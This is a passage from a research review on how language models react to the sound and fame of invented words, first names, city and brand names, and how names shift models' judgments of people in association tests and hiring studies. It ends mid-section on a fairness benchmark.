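The first result is weaker than it looks because each consonant appears in 20 pairs. A regression fitted without the pair "k" and "m" still has 19 other pairs containing "k" and 19 containing "m". From these it can largely estimate where each letter stands, even if the features don't explain why. Holding out a whole letter removes all of its pairs, and the weak result shows that the features alone do not determine a letter's profile. Something else must contribute, such as the words in which the letter appears or how rare it is. In the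 reading experiments, people tended to choose the rarer letter as spikier and less pleasant when one of the two was "z", "q", "j", "x", "k" or "v". But Zhao found that adjusting for letter frequency changed the results by at most 4.6 percentage points on any scale.

### Real words in disguise

An invented word can remind a reader of a real one, and models seem to make heavy use of such resemblances. In *Do LLMs Agree with Humans on Emotional Associations to Nonsense Words?*, Miyakawa, Matsuhira and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge 272 invented words that 120 English speakers had already judged in an earlier study. The model saw four words at a time and chose the one it associated most with an emotion, such as joy, and the one it associated least. Each word appeared in 24 groups of four, and its score was

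score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

Miyakawa and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with the human ones for six emotions. The average correlation was 0.40, ranging from 0.26 for surprise to 0.47 for disgust. Two halves of the human judgments had an average correlation of 0.69, so GPT-4 matched people much less closely than people matched each other. It still did much better than an earlier statistical model trained on the emotions of real words, which reached 0.17 at best.

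GPT-4 also had to explain its choices. Its explanations linked "juy" and "roice" with joy because they resemble "joy" and "rejoice", and "voathe" with disgust because it resembles "loathe". Miyakawa and colleagues suggest that disgust came out highest because more of the invented words resembled real words related to disgust. A model's explanation doesn't prove how it reached its answer, but these resemblances are plain enough that human judges probably noticed them too.

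Lookalikes could affect Zhao's ratings too. A model might rate "brev" as light or small because it resembles "brevity". Averaging over about 20 pairs reduces the effect of any one lookalike, but it would not remove an effect shared by many words with the same letter. For example, if many English words that contain "x" have harsh meanings, a model might rate every invented word with an "x" as somewhat harsher.

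### Guessing what a word means

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025), in *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 invent the words itself. They told it about a fictional South American tribe whose words sound like what they mean, and asked for the tribe's words for 68 ordinary meanings. For "movement" it invented "looana". They ran the prompt in both Czech and German to see whether the language mattered.

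Czech and German speakers, 672 in all, matched two words invented by GPT-4 with two real words. They were right in 65.8% to 72.5% of cases, depending on the group and the word list, compared with 50% for random guessing. In an earlier study with the same design, Czech speakers had scored 57.3% with Turkish words, 60.0% with Japanese and 60.9% with Hindi. GPT-4's invented words were therefore easier to match than real words from an unfamiliar language, and they were not noticeably tailored to speakers of the language in the prompt.

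Models did better than people. GPT-4 scored 75.1% on the Czech list and 80.3% on the German one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.5% and 82.2%. GPT-4 might have had an advantage because it had invented the words, but Claude had not invented them and scored slightly higher. The two models also tended to succeed and fail on the same words, with correlations of about 0.7, compared with about 0.5 between Czech and German speakers. The models may share conventions about what an expressive word should look like more than people do.

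Some of this success has little to do with sound symbolism. Marklová and colleagues found that word length was the most important cue they measured. The models did better when the longer invented word belonged to the longer real word. They usually also did better when the invented word sounded similar to the real one. A model could score well above chance by matching words by length, without linking any letter to any quality.

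### Size and vowels

People tend to expect words with "i" to name small things and words with "a" or "o" to name large ones. In *Magnitude symbolism without sound*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Kowalczyk (2026) tested three models on this with 40 invented words. The words, such as "ibib", came from a 2010 study of Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean speakers. The prompt described someone who looks into a box, finds a jewel and calls it by one of these words. The model had to rate the jewel's size from 1 to 4.

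Kowalczyk calculated each rating by averaging the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model assigned 60% to "2" and 40% to "3", its rating was 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. This captures small differences that a single whole number would hide. Kowalczyk also presented the words in ordinary spelling, in phonetic symbols and in phonetic symbols separated by spaces, and repeated the test with scales of two and eight points.

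The results differed by model:

- GPT-4o mini came closest to people. It rated words with vowels made at the front of the mouth, such as "i", as smaller than words with back vowels (*t* = 4.76 on the four-point scale, where a value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance). It also rated words with "p", "t" or "k" as smaller than words with "b", "d" or "g".
- DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same consonant effect, but no reliable difference between front and back vowels.
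- Qwen3.5-9B reversed part of the human pattern. It rated words with "a" as smaller than words with high vowels such as "i" (*t* = 4.58).

These effects were fragile. On the four-point scale with spaced phonetic symbols, GPT-4o mini also rated words with high vowels as larger than words with "a", the opposite of the usual human pattern. DeepSeek-V3.1 often failed to give a number on the eight-point scale. With so many combinations of model, scale and spelling, a few results would be significant by chance, so the weaker ones need repeating. The reversal in Qwen3.5-9B is too strong to be explained by chance, and it shows that a model can have a consistent association that people do not share.

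### Pelcra and Pelcrad

The best-known early experiment of this kind used invented personal names. In English, women's names end in a vowel more often than men's names do, and people use this pattern to guess the sex of someone with an unfamiliar name. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) had models complete 16 sentence openings. Each opening had one version with a name ending in a consonant, such as "Although Pelcrad was sick", and another with a name ending in a vowel, such as "Pelcra". The researchers counted how often the models continued with "she", "her" or "hers".

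The February 2023 version of ChatGPT used a feminine pronoun for 25% of invented names ending in a consonant and 71% of those ending in a vowel. For Vicuna, a smaller open model, the figures were 2% and 40%.

Later experiments repeated the test on other models. Duan, Li and Cai (2024), in *MacBehaviour*, found the same tendency in GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and a newer Vicuna. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, also gathered new answers from people, who used feminine pronouns for 7% of the consonant-ending names and 54% of the vowel-ending ones. The gap was almost the same for people (47 percentage points) as for ChatGPT (46), but ChatGPT used feminine pronouns more often for both kinds of name.

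The same researchers studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with no post-training as an assistant. Using half of the names, they identified the 50 neurons (individual units in the network) that contributed most to the model's preference for the expected pronoun. When they switched these neurons off and tested the other half of the names, the preference fell from 0.51 to 0.03 on the model's internal scale. Switching off 50 random neurons left it at 0.52, and doubling the activity of the chosen neurons raised it to 1.13. A small part of the network therefore seems to produce most of the preference, although the preference itself just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

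Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, gave the test to 20 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3, and compared their answers with those of about 1,900 people. On a scale where 100 means that a model gives each answer exactly as often as people do, the models scored between 53 and 70 on the names. GPT-4o, at 63, was only slightly more humanlike than GPT-3.5, at 61. A model could get a middling score either by exaggerating the human pattern or by barely showing it, so the scores do not show how strong the association was. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the percentages for ChatGPT may not hold for current models.

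### Whether models just recite the literature

The models' answers in these experiments could still come from training text about sound symbolism, either through particular words they memorized or through general rules they learned.

It is easier to test whether models have memorized particular words. Cai and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether 20 invented words named round or spiky shapes. It answered "round" for 79% of the round-sounding words and 49% of the spiky-sounding ones. The pattern held when the researchers left out "maluma" and "takete", which the original human study had used as examples. Zhao's words are stronger evidence against memorization because a model wrote them for the experiment, while Kowalczyk's are weaker because all 40 come from a published paper.

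A model can judge a word it has never seen by applying a general rule it has read, such as that "i" sounds small. On average, the models in Jeong and colleagues' experiment beat the score for guessing on 13 of the 19 scales for invented words. But the expected answers were based on published human ratings, so a model that had learned those ratings would also have done well.

Kowalczyk argues against recitation by noting that phonetic symbols often produced clearer effects than ordinary spelling. This is not convincing, because linguists use phonetic symbols to write about sound symbolism, so the symbols could just as easily prompt a model to draw on that literature. Marklová and colleagues point out that their models did not cite research when explaining their guesses, but this is weak evidence too. GPT-4's explanations are a poor guide to where its answers come from, since it often gave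 one reason when it invented a word and a different one when it guessed the word's meaning.

Earlier research concentrated on a limited set of sounds, so the letter contrasts it neglected are a better test of whether models are reciting known answers. Zhao's pairs include some of these contrasts, such as "y" with "d". The models rated "bityoy" as brighter than "bitdod", and 87% of readers agreed. Few textbooks are likely to discuss the brightness of "y", so the models probably didn't recite this answer.

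However, one rule can cover many contrasts. The rule that "l", "m", "n" and similar consonants sound round and smooth gives an answer for every pair that sets one of them against a "k" or a "t", whether or not anyone has published on that pair. Zhao did not report separate results for contrasts that no known rule covers. The poor predictions for held-out letters offer a little evidence that the models did more than apply simple rules about pronunciation. If they had only applied such rules, the regression should have picked them up from the other letters and predicted the missing letter well. The models probably also learned something about individual letters, most likely from the words that contain them.

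The Pelcra and Pelcrad result is the hardest to explain as a model reciting linguistics it has read. The prompt was a sentence to complete and never mentioned sex or sound, and a model can learn the pattern from ordinary names without reading any linguistics. This is also the only one of these experiments in which a model used an association without being asked about it. In the others, models were asked directly for a quality, a feeling or a meaning, so the results show only what models can report.

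## Which names models prefer for babies, cities and products

Blumer and colleagues tested whether a name's features affect what a model chooses, not just what it can report. They asked five models to choose between two names without telling them which features to consider. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B, all fairly small and from 2025 or early 2026.

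### How the comparisons worked

The researchers used 200 common American first names, 199 city names made up by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 200 random whole numbers below 1,000. The numbers served as a baseline, since there is rarely a reason to like 612 more than 487. Within each domain, the researchers arranged the items in a circle in random order and paired each with its two neighbours, which gave about 200 pairs.

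A typical question was "Which of these two names do you prefer?", followed by the names and an instruction to reply with only the chosen name. The questions never mentioned a baby. Parents who ask for help naming a daughter give the model more context, so its preferences might differ.

For each feature, such as starting with a vowel, Blumer and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of comparisons won by the item that had the feature or more of it. They left out pairs that tied on the feature. A win rate of 0.5 means no preference.

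Features often occur together, which makes win rates hard to interpret. If recently popular names also contain more vowels, a model that likes only recent names will seem to like vowels too. Blumer and colleagues therefore also fitted a logistic model, which estimates the contribution of each feature with the others taken into account:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* · (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)))

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ list the features of the two items, and *β* lists a weight for each feature. The dot means to multiply the difference in each feature by that feature's weight and add up the results.

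Suppose two names differ only in that one starts with a vowel, and that name wins 60% of the time. Its odds of winning are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and the weight *β* is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.41. Because weights add, odds multiply, so a name with one advantage worth odds of 1.5 and another worth odds of 3 has odds of 4.5 and should win about 82% of the time.

### Which first names won

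This table shows the win rates for some of the features of first names:

| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| More common among babies born in 2020 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Larger share of vowels | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Larger share of soft "bouba" letters | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
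| More common in the whole population | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Longer | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| More common among babies born in 1960 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

An initial vowel and recent popularity have the largest effects. The vowel result is based on less data, because only 31% of the pairs had exactly one name that started with a vowel. Names with more rare letters, such as "x" and "v", had even higher win rates, from 0.68 to 0.97, but only about 12 pairs differed on this feature.

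The models seem to follow fashion, preferring names that parents chose in 2020 to names that parents chose in 1960. How common a name is in the whole population made almost no difference, so the models were not simply choosing the most familiar name. But all 200 names are common, and a comparison with rare names might give a different result.

The features do not include whether a name is usually male or female. If a model preferred women's names, and those names had more vowels, it would appear to prefer vowels. There is weak evidence against this explanation. Final vowels are more common in women's names, but their win rate was close to 0.5 for most models and ranged only from 0.46 to 0.65.

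When choosing between numbers, the models also picked the larger one 70% to 79% of the time, and picked primes over other numbers 60% to 73% of the time. A consistent preference therefore does not show that a model has any sensible basis for choosing.

### Whether soft sounds matter

The effect of soft letters is the most relevant to sound symbolism and one of the weakest. Blumer and colleagues write that soft sounds had win rates above 0.57 for both names and cities, but their table gives 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on names.

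To check what win rates could arise by luck, they also ranked all the names at random, let the higher-ranked name win every comparison, and calculated the win rate for each feature. Three such rankings gave soft letters win rates of 0.58, 0.48 and 0.52.

This can happen because 200 pairs is a small number. A ranking unrelated to soft letters may still favour them in these pairs by chance, and asking about each pair 100 times doesn't correct that. In the full permutation test, Blumer and colleagues repeated the procedure 25,000 times to find the range of win rates that luck produces. For 200 pairs arranged in a circle, about 95% of random rankings should give a win rate between roughly 0.42 and 0.58. The win rates for recent popularity and an initial vowel are well outside this range for most models. Those for soft letters are just outside it for four models and inside it for Claude Haiku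 4.5. With 14 name features tested, it would not be surprising if one fell slightly outside the range by luck.

The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models share other preferences. If recently popular names tend to have softer letters, every model that likes recent names will seem to like soft letters. The city results are better evidence of a preference for soft letters, since they come from a different set of words. Soft letters had win rates of 0.57 to 0.61 for cities across the four models tested, which did not include Qwen.

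The permutation test cannot separate features that occur together, so Blumer and colleagues also built minimal pairs, matching the other features as closely as they could. The logistic model predicted the win rates in these new pairs well, with a correlation of 0.88 for names. Recent popularity had a larger effect than before, and the more recently popular name won 75% to 86% of the time.

The paper gives no minimal-pair result for soft letters. The logistic model's predictions for names were off by 0.078 on average, about as much as the effect of soft letters in most language models, so they can't be used to confirm the effect either. Language models may slightly prefer soft-sounding names, but the evidence that they prefer recent names is far stronger.

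Blumer and colleagues present multiples of 10 as an example of a preference that stayed the same in the original comparisons and the minimal pairs, but their figures contradict this. Multiples of 10 won only 37% to 52% of the time in the original comparisons, but 81% to 85% of the time in the minimal pairs. Both results could be right. Multiples of 10 are never prime and tend to have a low digit sum, and models disfavour both traits, so multiples of 10 might lose in random pairs and win in matched ones.

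### How the question changes the answer

All 50 wordings asked for the same thing, but some changed which features mattered. When Blumer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which name it would "put first", it overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in the alphabet, which is a reasonable reading of the question. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also gave unusual results, which are harder to explain.

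Some of the differences between wordings followed patterns. Models tended to choose the option listed first when the prompt was a command such as "Please indicate", and the second when it was a question with a phrase inserted in the middle. Wordings about deciding or judging produced stronger preferences than wordings about feelings or beauty. These patterns are tentative, because a language model sorted the 50 wordings into the categories.

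The effect of wording also varied between models. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and domain, win rates differed between wordings far more than chance would explain. Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear effect of wording on names or numbers. Overall, wording accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation in results.

Wording also affected how consistent the choices were. A consistent judge who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C, so a single ranking can fit all of its choices. In an earlier set of comparisons, Blumer and colleagues looked for the ranking that fit the most choices. When they took the majority answer over all 50 wordings, only 7% of the choices between names conflicted with the best ranking. For single wordings, usually 10% to 28% did. Asking a model once, in one wording, therefore gives a noisier picture of its preferences.

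The order of the options strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82% of the time but had almost no order preference for cities. GPT-5 Mini had almost no order preference for names but chose the first-listed city only 39% of the time. Blumer and colleagues write that all the models favoured the first-listed name, but two of them chose it only 51% of the time.

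Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82% of the time. Presenting each pair in both orders keeps this from favouring any particular name, but such a strong order preference still hides other preferences. If the model always chose the more recent name when it came first, it would have to choose the older name 64% of the time when that came first to reach 82% overall. The more recent name would then win 100% of comparisons in one order and 36% in the other, for a win rate of 0.68. That is the highest value possible, and the actual win rate was 0.65. Claude Haiku 4.5 may therefore prefer recent names as strongly as the other models do, even though its win rate is lower.

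Randomness in the models' answers had little effect on the win rates for names. When Blumer and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token, for three of the models, none of these rates changed by more than 0.03.

### Themes in a model's own list

People often ask a model to list ideas and then pick the best one, and the city names show how these two steps can interact. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed names one theme at a time. Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell appeared in a row, as did 18 places from the video game *The Sims 4*.

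The model later preferred some of these themes to others, although it saw only two names at a time and not the list. Under nearly every wording, it favoured ancient cities, places from mythology and the *Sims* locations. It disfavoured names based on chess and on medieval trades, such as "Cooper's Barrel". When Blumer and colleagues assigned the cities to themes at random, they found no preferences this strong.

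Length may explain some of this. All four models tended to prefer shorter city names, and "Rome" and "Troy" are much shorter than "Blacksmith's Forge". But "Magnolia Promenade" and "Henford-on-Bagley" are long and belong to the favoured *Sims* theme, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Fame may also matter, since the list was meant to be fictional but included Rome, Athens and Alexandria.

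The themes could also explain why cities from later in the list did slightly better. The three favoured themes all appear in the last 60 or so names, while the trades and chess names come in the middle. In one passage, Blumer and colleagues describe a preference for cities generated earlier, but their table shows that the earlier city won only 42% to 49% of the time.

A model that makes a list and then chooses from it influences the result twice, first through the themes it includes and then through its preferences among them. Shuffling the list before asking for a choice would remove any effect of order, but not the model's preference for certain themes.

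### The sound of a brand name

Marketing researchers have studied for decades how the sound of a brand name affects people's judgments of a product. Stanford Magazine's *FARM REPORT* describes an experiment with pairs of made-up names that differed in one vowel. People thought a laptop called Dutal would be bigger than one called Detal, and that Nullen ketchup would be thicker than Nellen ketchup.

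Whether people like a name depends on the product. In *Phonetic Symbolism and Brand Name Preference*, people preferred vowels that suggest something small and sharp in names for a knife or a convertible, but liked them less for a hammer or a sport utility vehicle.

Some of this research has held up better than the rest of sensory marketing. In 2022, Motoki and Iseki tried to replicate ten influential findings in the field, and only two fully replicated. One of the two was from Klink's *Creating Brand Names With Meaning* (2000). Motoki and Iseki also partly replicated a finding from Yorkston and Menon's *A Sound Idea* (2004) that people use the sounds in a brand name to infer what the product is like.

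Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of language models, in which a model chooses between invented brand names that differ only in sound. The results for first names are a poor substitute, because a model that prefers "bouba" sounds in a first name might not prefer them in a brand. According to the review *The connotative meanings of sound symbolism in brand names*, people tend to associate back vowels such as "o" and voiced consonants such as "b", which are typical "bouba" sounds, with strength but also with a less favourable evaluation.

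A good test would use new words and at least two products. A model that preferred the "o" name for a hammer and the "i" name for a knife would be matching sound to product, while one that preferred the "o" name for both would be favouring "o" regardless of the product.

Older naming software had preferences that anyone could inspect. Hiranandani, Maneriker and Jhamtani (2017), in *Generating Appealing Brand Names*, built a program that blended words into names such as "SplitWise" and scored each one with this formula:

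appeal = 2.18 × readability + 1.63 × pronounceability + 0.91 × memorability + 1.05 × uniqueness

The formula's weights were learned from 20 people's rankings of 45 names. Readability depended only on the number of syllables, and pronounceability on how often the name's letter combinations occur in English. The formula did not measure whether a name's sound suited the product. A language model may have similar preferences, but researchers have to infer them from its choices.

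### Recognition and fame

Experiments with real brands show that models respond strongly to familiar brand names. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) used software agents to simulate online shoppers and renamed a Neutrogena product "Neutrovia", leaving everything else unchanged. After ten rounds, the original had 468 likes and the renamed version had 332, or 29% fewer. Because the two names look and sound much alike, the drop is more likely due to the loss of a familiar name, although a single pair of names cannot rule out an effect of sound.

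In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and ingredients. One product had a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented brands, such as "PureGlow Essence" and "AquaVita Rejuvenate". The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, so even if some of the invented names sounded appealing, that was not enough to get them recommended.

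Brand recognition mattered much less once the products differed. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand rated just 0.075 stars higher than a real one would be chosen half the time. This is an average, and the models varied widely. At the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time. Claude Sonnet chose it only 22% of the time, and less than half the time at every advantage tested.

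Chu and Hou also report that brand explained 1.2% of the variation in rankings, while ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4%. These shares depend on how large the researchers made the differences in quality. Brand had a large effect where quality didn't determine the ranking. Among products of medium quality, real brands ranked 1.5 out of 10 on average and invented ones 5.6.

An invented brand differs from a famous one in two ways, because the model doesn't know it and because it isn't popular. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, separated the two. They took 24 shopping questions from the Italian market and gave four models five product pages to rank for each. On one page they changed the names of the brand and product, and kept the rest of the text the same. A lower number means a better rank:

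| Names on the page | Average rank |
|---|---|
| True brand, true product | 3.21 |
| True brand, invented product | 3.35 |
| Better-known brand, invented product | 3.41 |
| Less-known brand, invented product | 3.46 |
| Invented brand, invented product | 3.65 |

The page ranked 0.44 places higher with its true names than with invented ones. Using a brand the model recognized helped, but greater fame added little or nothing. A less-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented one, and a better-known brand gained only another 0.05 places, which could be chance.

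Fame matters more when a model must come up with the brands itself. Monaco and colleagues also collected 19,200 answers to shopping questions from three models. The most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Letting the models search the web did not weaken the link between a brand's popularity and how often they mentioned it. Popular brands may also be better, so this result alone does not show bias against less popular brands. The experiment that kept the page content identical is stronger evidence of bias.

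### Country of origin

Whether a brand is global or local can affect a model's choice of words even when no brand is named. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, had four models complete sentences about products with a positive, neutral or negative word. The models tended to give global brands such as Nike more positive words than local brands such as Jmofs, a Nigerian shoe brand. The researchers then replaced the names with "global brand" or "local brand". For GPT-4o, the correlation between the type of brand and how positive the word was rose from 0.14 to 0.39, and the sound of the names cannot explain the preference in this second test.

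This preference mostly reversed when the user gave a home country and said that both options cost the same. Three of the models then recommended the local brand 75% to 85% of the time, while Gemma-7B still chose the global one 77% of the time. These models are now old, but the result shows that one line of context can reverse a model's preference.

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek more than 2,000 realistic questions about topics such as hotels, running shoes and electric cars. GPT and Gemini clearly favoured American brands and places, whatever kind of customer was asking. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was more balanced. GPT and Gemini may have associated the United States with quality, or their training data may have contained more about American companies.

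### Naming a brand and recommending one

Models often recommend a different brand from the one they name first. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 product categories. The models most often named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. Compared with asking models to "name" a brand, asking them to "choose" one changed the most common answer in 6 categories, and asking them to recommend one changed it in 16. Asking for recommendations and then asking which one the model would pick changed it in 26.

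The new choices were usually smaller or more specialised brands, such as Firefox instead of Chrome and Seiko instead of Rolex. A model's recommendation therefore depends on more than how often a brand appears in its training text.

Parikh traced part of this preference to post-training, using three series of open models with a published version from each training stage. But the base models already linked some of the recommended brands with advice. One base model completed a sentence recommending a good web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10.

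The largest shift came with direct preference optimisation, a stage of post-training that uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the preferred one. Parikh compared the probabilities of the two brands and found that this stage raised the recommended brand's share by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet the training pairs contained almost no advice about brands. In 260,000 pairs for one series, the preferred answer named the recommended brand only three times. The shift also went beyond brands, as when one model, asked to choose a sauce, gave pesto a 5% chance before post-training and 67% after this stage.

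Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the models that judged which training answers were better. In the one series where GPT-4o was the only judge, this stage of training moved choices 8 percentage points towards GPT-4o's favourite brands. The evidence is indirect, because Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that judged the training answers.

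## How names change judgments of people

A personal name can suggest sex, ethnicity and class, so a model that responds to names may treat equally qualified people differently. Some researchers test what a model associates with a name. Others change the name on an application to see whether the score, salary or decision changes.

### Association tests

Psychologists often use the Implicit Association Test to measure people's automatic associations. Participants sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys, and each key stands for two categories, such as "flower" and "pleasant". Some people recognise "tulip" as a flower faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words. Psychologists infer that these people associate flowers with pleasantness.

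In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan measured how close names lay to pleasant and unpleasant words in word embeddings learned from ordinary web text. European American names lay closer to the pleasant words than African American names did. The method requires access to the embeddings, which companies rarely publish for their chatbots.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, introduced a version that needs only a prompt, now known as the LLM Word Association Test. The model receives a shuffled list of words and must write one of two names or labels after each. Half the words fit a stereotype of one group and half fit a stereotype of the other. The score is

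score = *a*/*A* + *b*/*B* − 1

where *A* is the number of words that fit the first group's stereotype and *a* is how many of them the model assigned to that group. *B* and *b* are the same for the second group.

GPT-4, for example, divided seven humanities subjects and seven sciences between "girl" and "boy". It assigned five of the humanities to "girl" and five of the sciences to "boy", so it scored 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1 and a perfectly reversed one scores −1. A model that wrote "girl" after every word would score 0, so a general preference for one label doesn't count as a stereotype. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each label received, but its worked example divides by category, as here. The two versions agree for GPT-4's answer.)

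Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 topics and found reliable associations on 19. GPT-4 was one of these models, although it had correctly answered that there was not enough information 98% of the time on a standard bias test. Some of the strongest results involve the words "black" and "dark" rather than names. The models tended to put negative words with them, but both are also ordinary words for colours and often have negative meanings. The effect was weaker for African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names.

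The researchers also tested whether stereotypes affected the models' decisions. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a married couple called Julia and Ben, then decided who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. In another, it decided which of two candidates, one Black and one White, should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. On average, the models leaned towards the stereotyped choice, though less strongly than in the association test.

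Bai and colleagues report that the association scores predict these decisions better than older measures based on embeddings. However, the workshop task is very similar to the association test, since the model again divides weddings and management between Julia and Ben. The model also wrote the profiles, so it could have introduced differences that justified its choice. In Abdullah X's experiment with Chilean surnames, models scored one detailed profile at a time, and there was almost no link between associations and decisions. Associations may affect decisions most when a model must divide two roles between two people and has little information about them.

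### When reasoning reduces the associations

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* describes the same test on newer models, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The researchers used 15 stereotypes and ran each one 50 times per condition. These are the average scores:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
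|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most convincing, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off within Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. They also switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked Llama 3.3 to think step by step, but neither model's results changed by an amount distinguishable from chance.

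On average across all the models, reasoning greatly weakened the link between gendered names and career or family words. It had almost no effect on how the models linked good or bad qualities with words for skin tone, such as "dark" and "light".

A second experiment used neutral words that usually appear near good or bad things. People "restore" peace and health, for example, but "cause" damage and illness. The models tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any of them. So reasoning does not weaken all learned associations. Some models may notice a familiar social stereotype while reasoning and avoid it, as their post-training encouraged them to, but the researchers did not check the reasoning text for this. If this is right, reasoning would protect less against associations that few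 people discuss as stereotypes, such as those of surnames.

### Famous surnames and their respellings

In *Algorithmic Inheritance*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate 600 surnames, half from the United States and half from Thailand. For each country, they chose 50 surnames of very rich people from the Forbes lists, 50 "legacy" surnames and 50 common ones, then added a respelled version of every surname. The American legacy surnames belong to well-known dynasties, and the Thai ones were gifts from the monarchy or belong to relatives of the royal family. The model answered ten questions about each surname on a scale from 0 to 10, three times in each of four conditions, for a total of 72,000 ratings.

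This table shows how many points higher the model rated elite surnames than common ones when it saw only the surname:

| Quality | Thailand: legacy | Thailand: rich | US: legacy | US: rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.67 | 0.89 | 2.25 | 1.93 |
| Intelligence | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The effects on decisions were less consistent. Thai legacy surnames raised the score for an executive job by only 0.14 points. In the United States, legacy and rich surnames lowered the score for an entry-level job by 0.57 and 0.51 points. The model may have treated members of rich families as unlikely to want such a job, in which case the same association could help an applicant for one position and hurt their chances for another.

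Surnames that the model rated as more intelligent also tended to get higher hiring scores, even within the same category. Each extra point for intelligence went with an extra 0.53 points for an executive job in the United States and 0.16 in Thailand. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that surnames affect the model's decisions mainly through perceived intelligence. This is plausible, but the same model gave both ratings based on the surname alone, so a general bias for or against the name could have raised or lowered both.

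The respellings help to separate the effect of a name's sound from the effect of its fame. The researchers swapped a single letter or pair of letters, such as "c" for "k" or "ph" for "f", so that most of the new names would sound about the same as the originals. The exceptions included swaps of "v" for "w" and some Thai respellings that relied on letters that look alike. A sound-alike should help nearly as much as the elite surname if the advantage comes from the sound, but should lose the advantage if it comes from the model recognising the family.

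Respelled Thai legacy surnames kept most of their advantage in perceived intelligence, scoring 0.51 points above common surnames. Respelled elite surnames generally did not keep their advantage in hiring and admissions. In the United States, they often scored below common surnames for executive jobs, entry-level jobs and places at international schools. In Thailand, respelled rich surnames scored lower for leadership, entry-level jobs, school places and political careers. The only exception was political careers in the United States, where respelled legacy and rich surnames gained 0.40 and 0.57 points.

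An elite surname therefore probably improves a hiring score because the model recognises it. This agrees with the experiment in which a shopping agent's favourite brand, Neutrogena, got fewer likes when it was renamed "Neutrovia". The intelligence ratings don't show that sound matters either. A respelled surname keeps most of the original's letters, so the model may partly recognise it. It is also rare, and the model may associate rarity with status. The lower hiring scores for respelled surnames could be a penalty for odd spelling. Comparing respelled elite surnames with respelled common ones, which the researchers also created, would help to rule this out.

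In the other three conditions, the model received each surname with good, mixed or poor qualifications. With good qualifications, legacy surnames no longer had a reliable effect on perceived intelligence. With poor ones, Thai legacy surnames added 0.09 points, compared with 0.66 when the model received only the surname. Pataranutaporn and colleagues interpret this as remaining bias, but the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Given only a surname, the model had no other basis for rating intelligence, and even a short list of grades and skills removed most of the effect.

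### Telling a name effect from noise

In most real uses, the model has information besides the name. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 short profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, with nothing to suggest sex or ethnicity. They gave each profile six names in turn, each suggesting a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B saw one profile at a time and made 7,909 decisions in total. In the hiring task, the models decided whether to interview the applicant and gave a score from 0 to 100.

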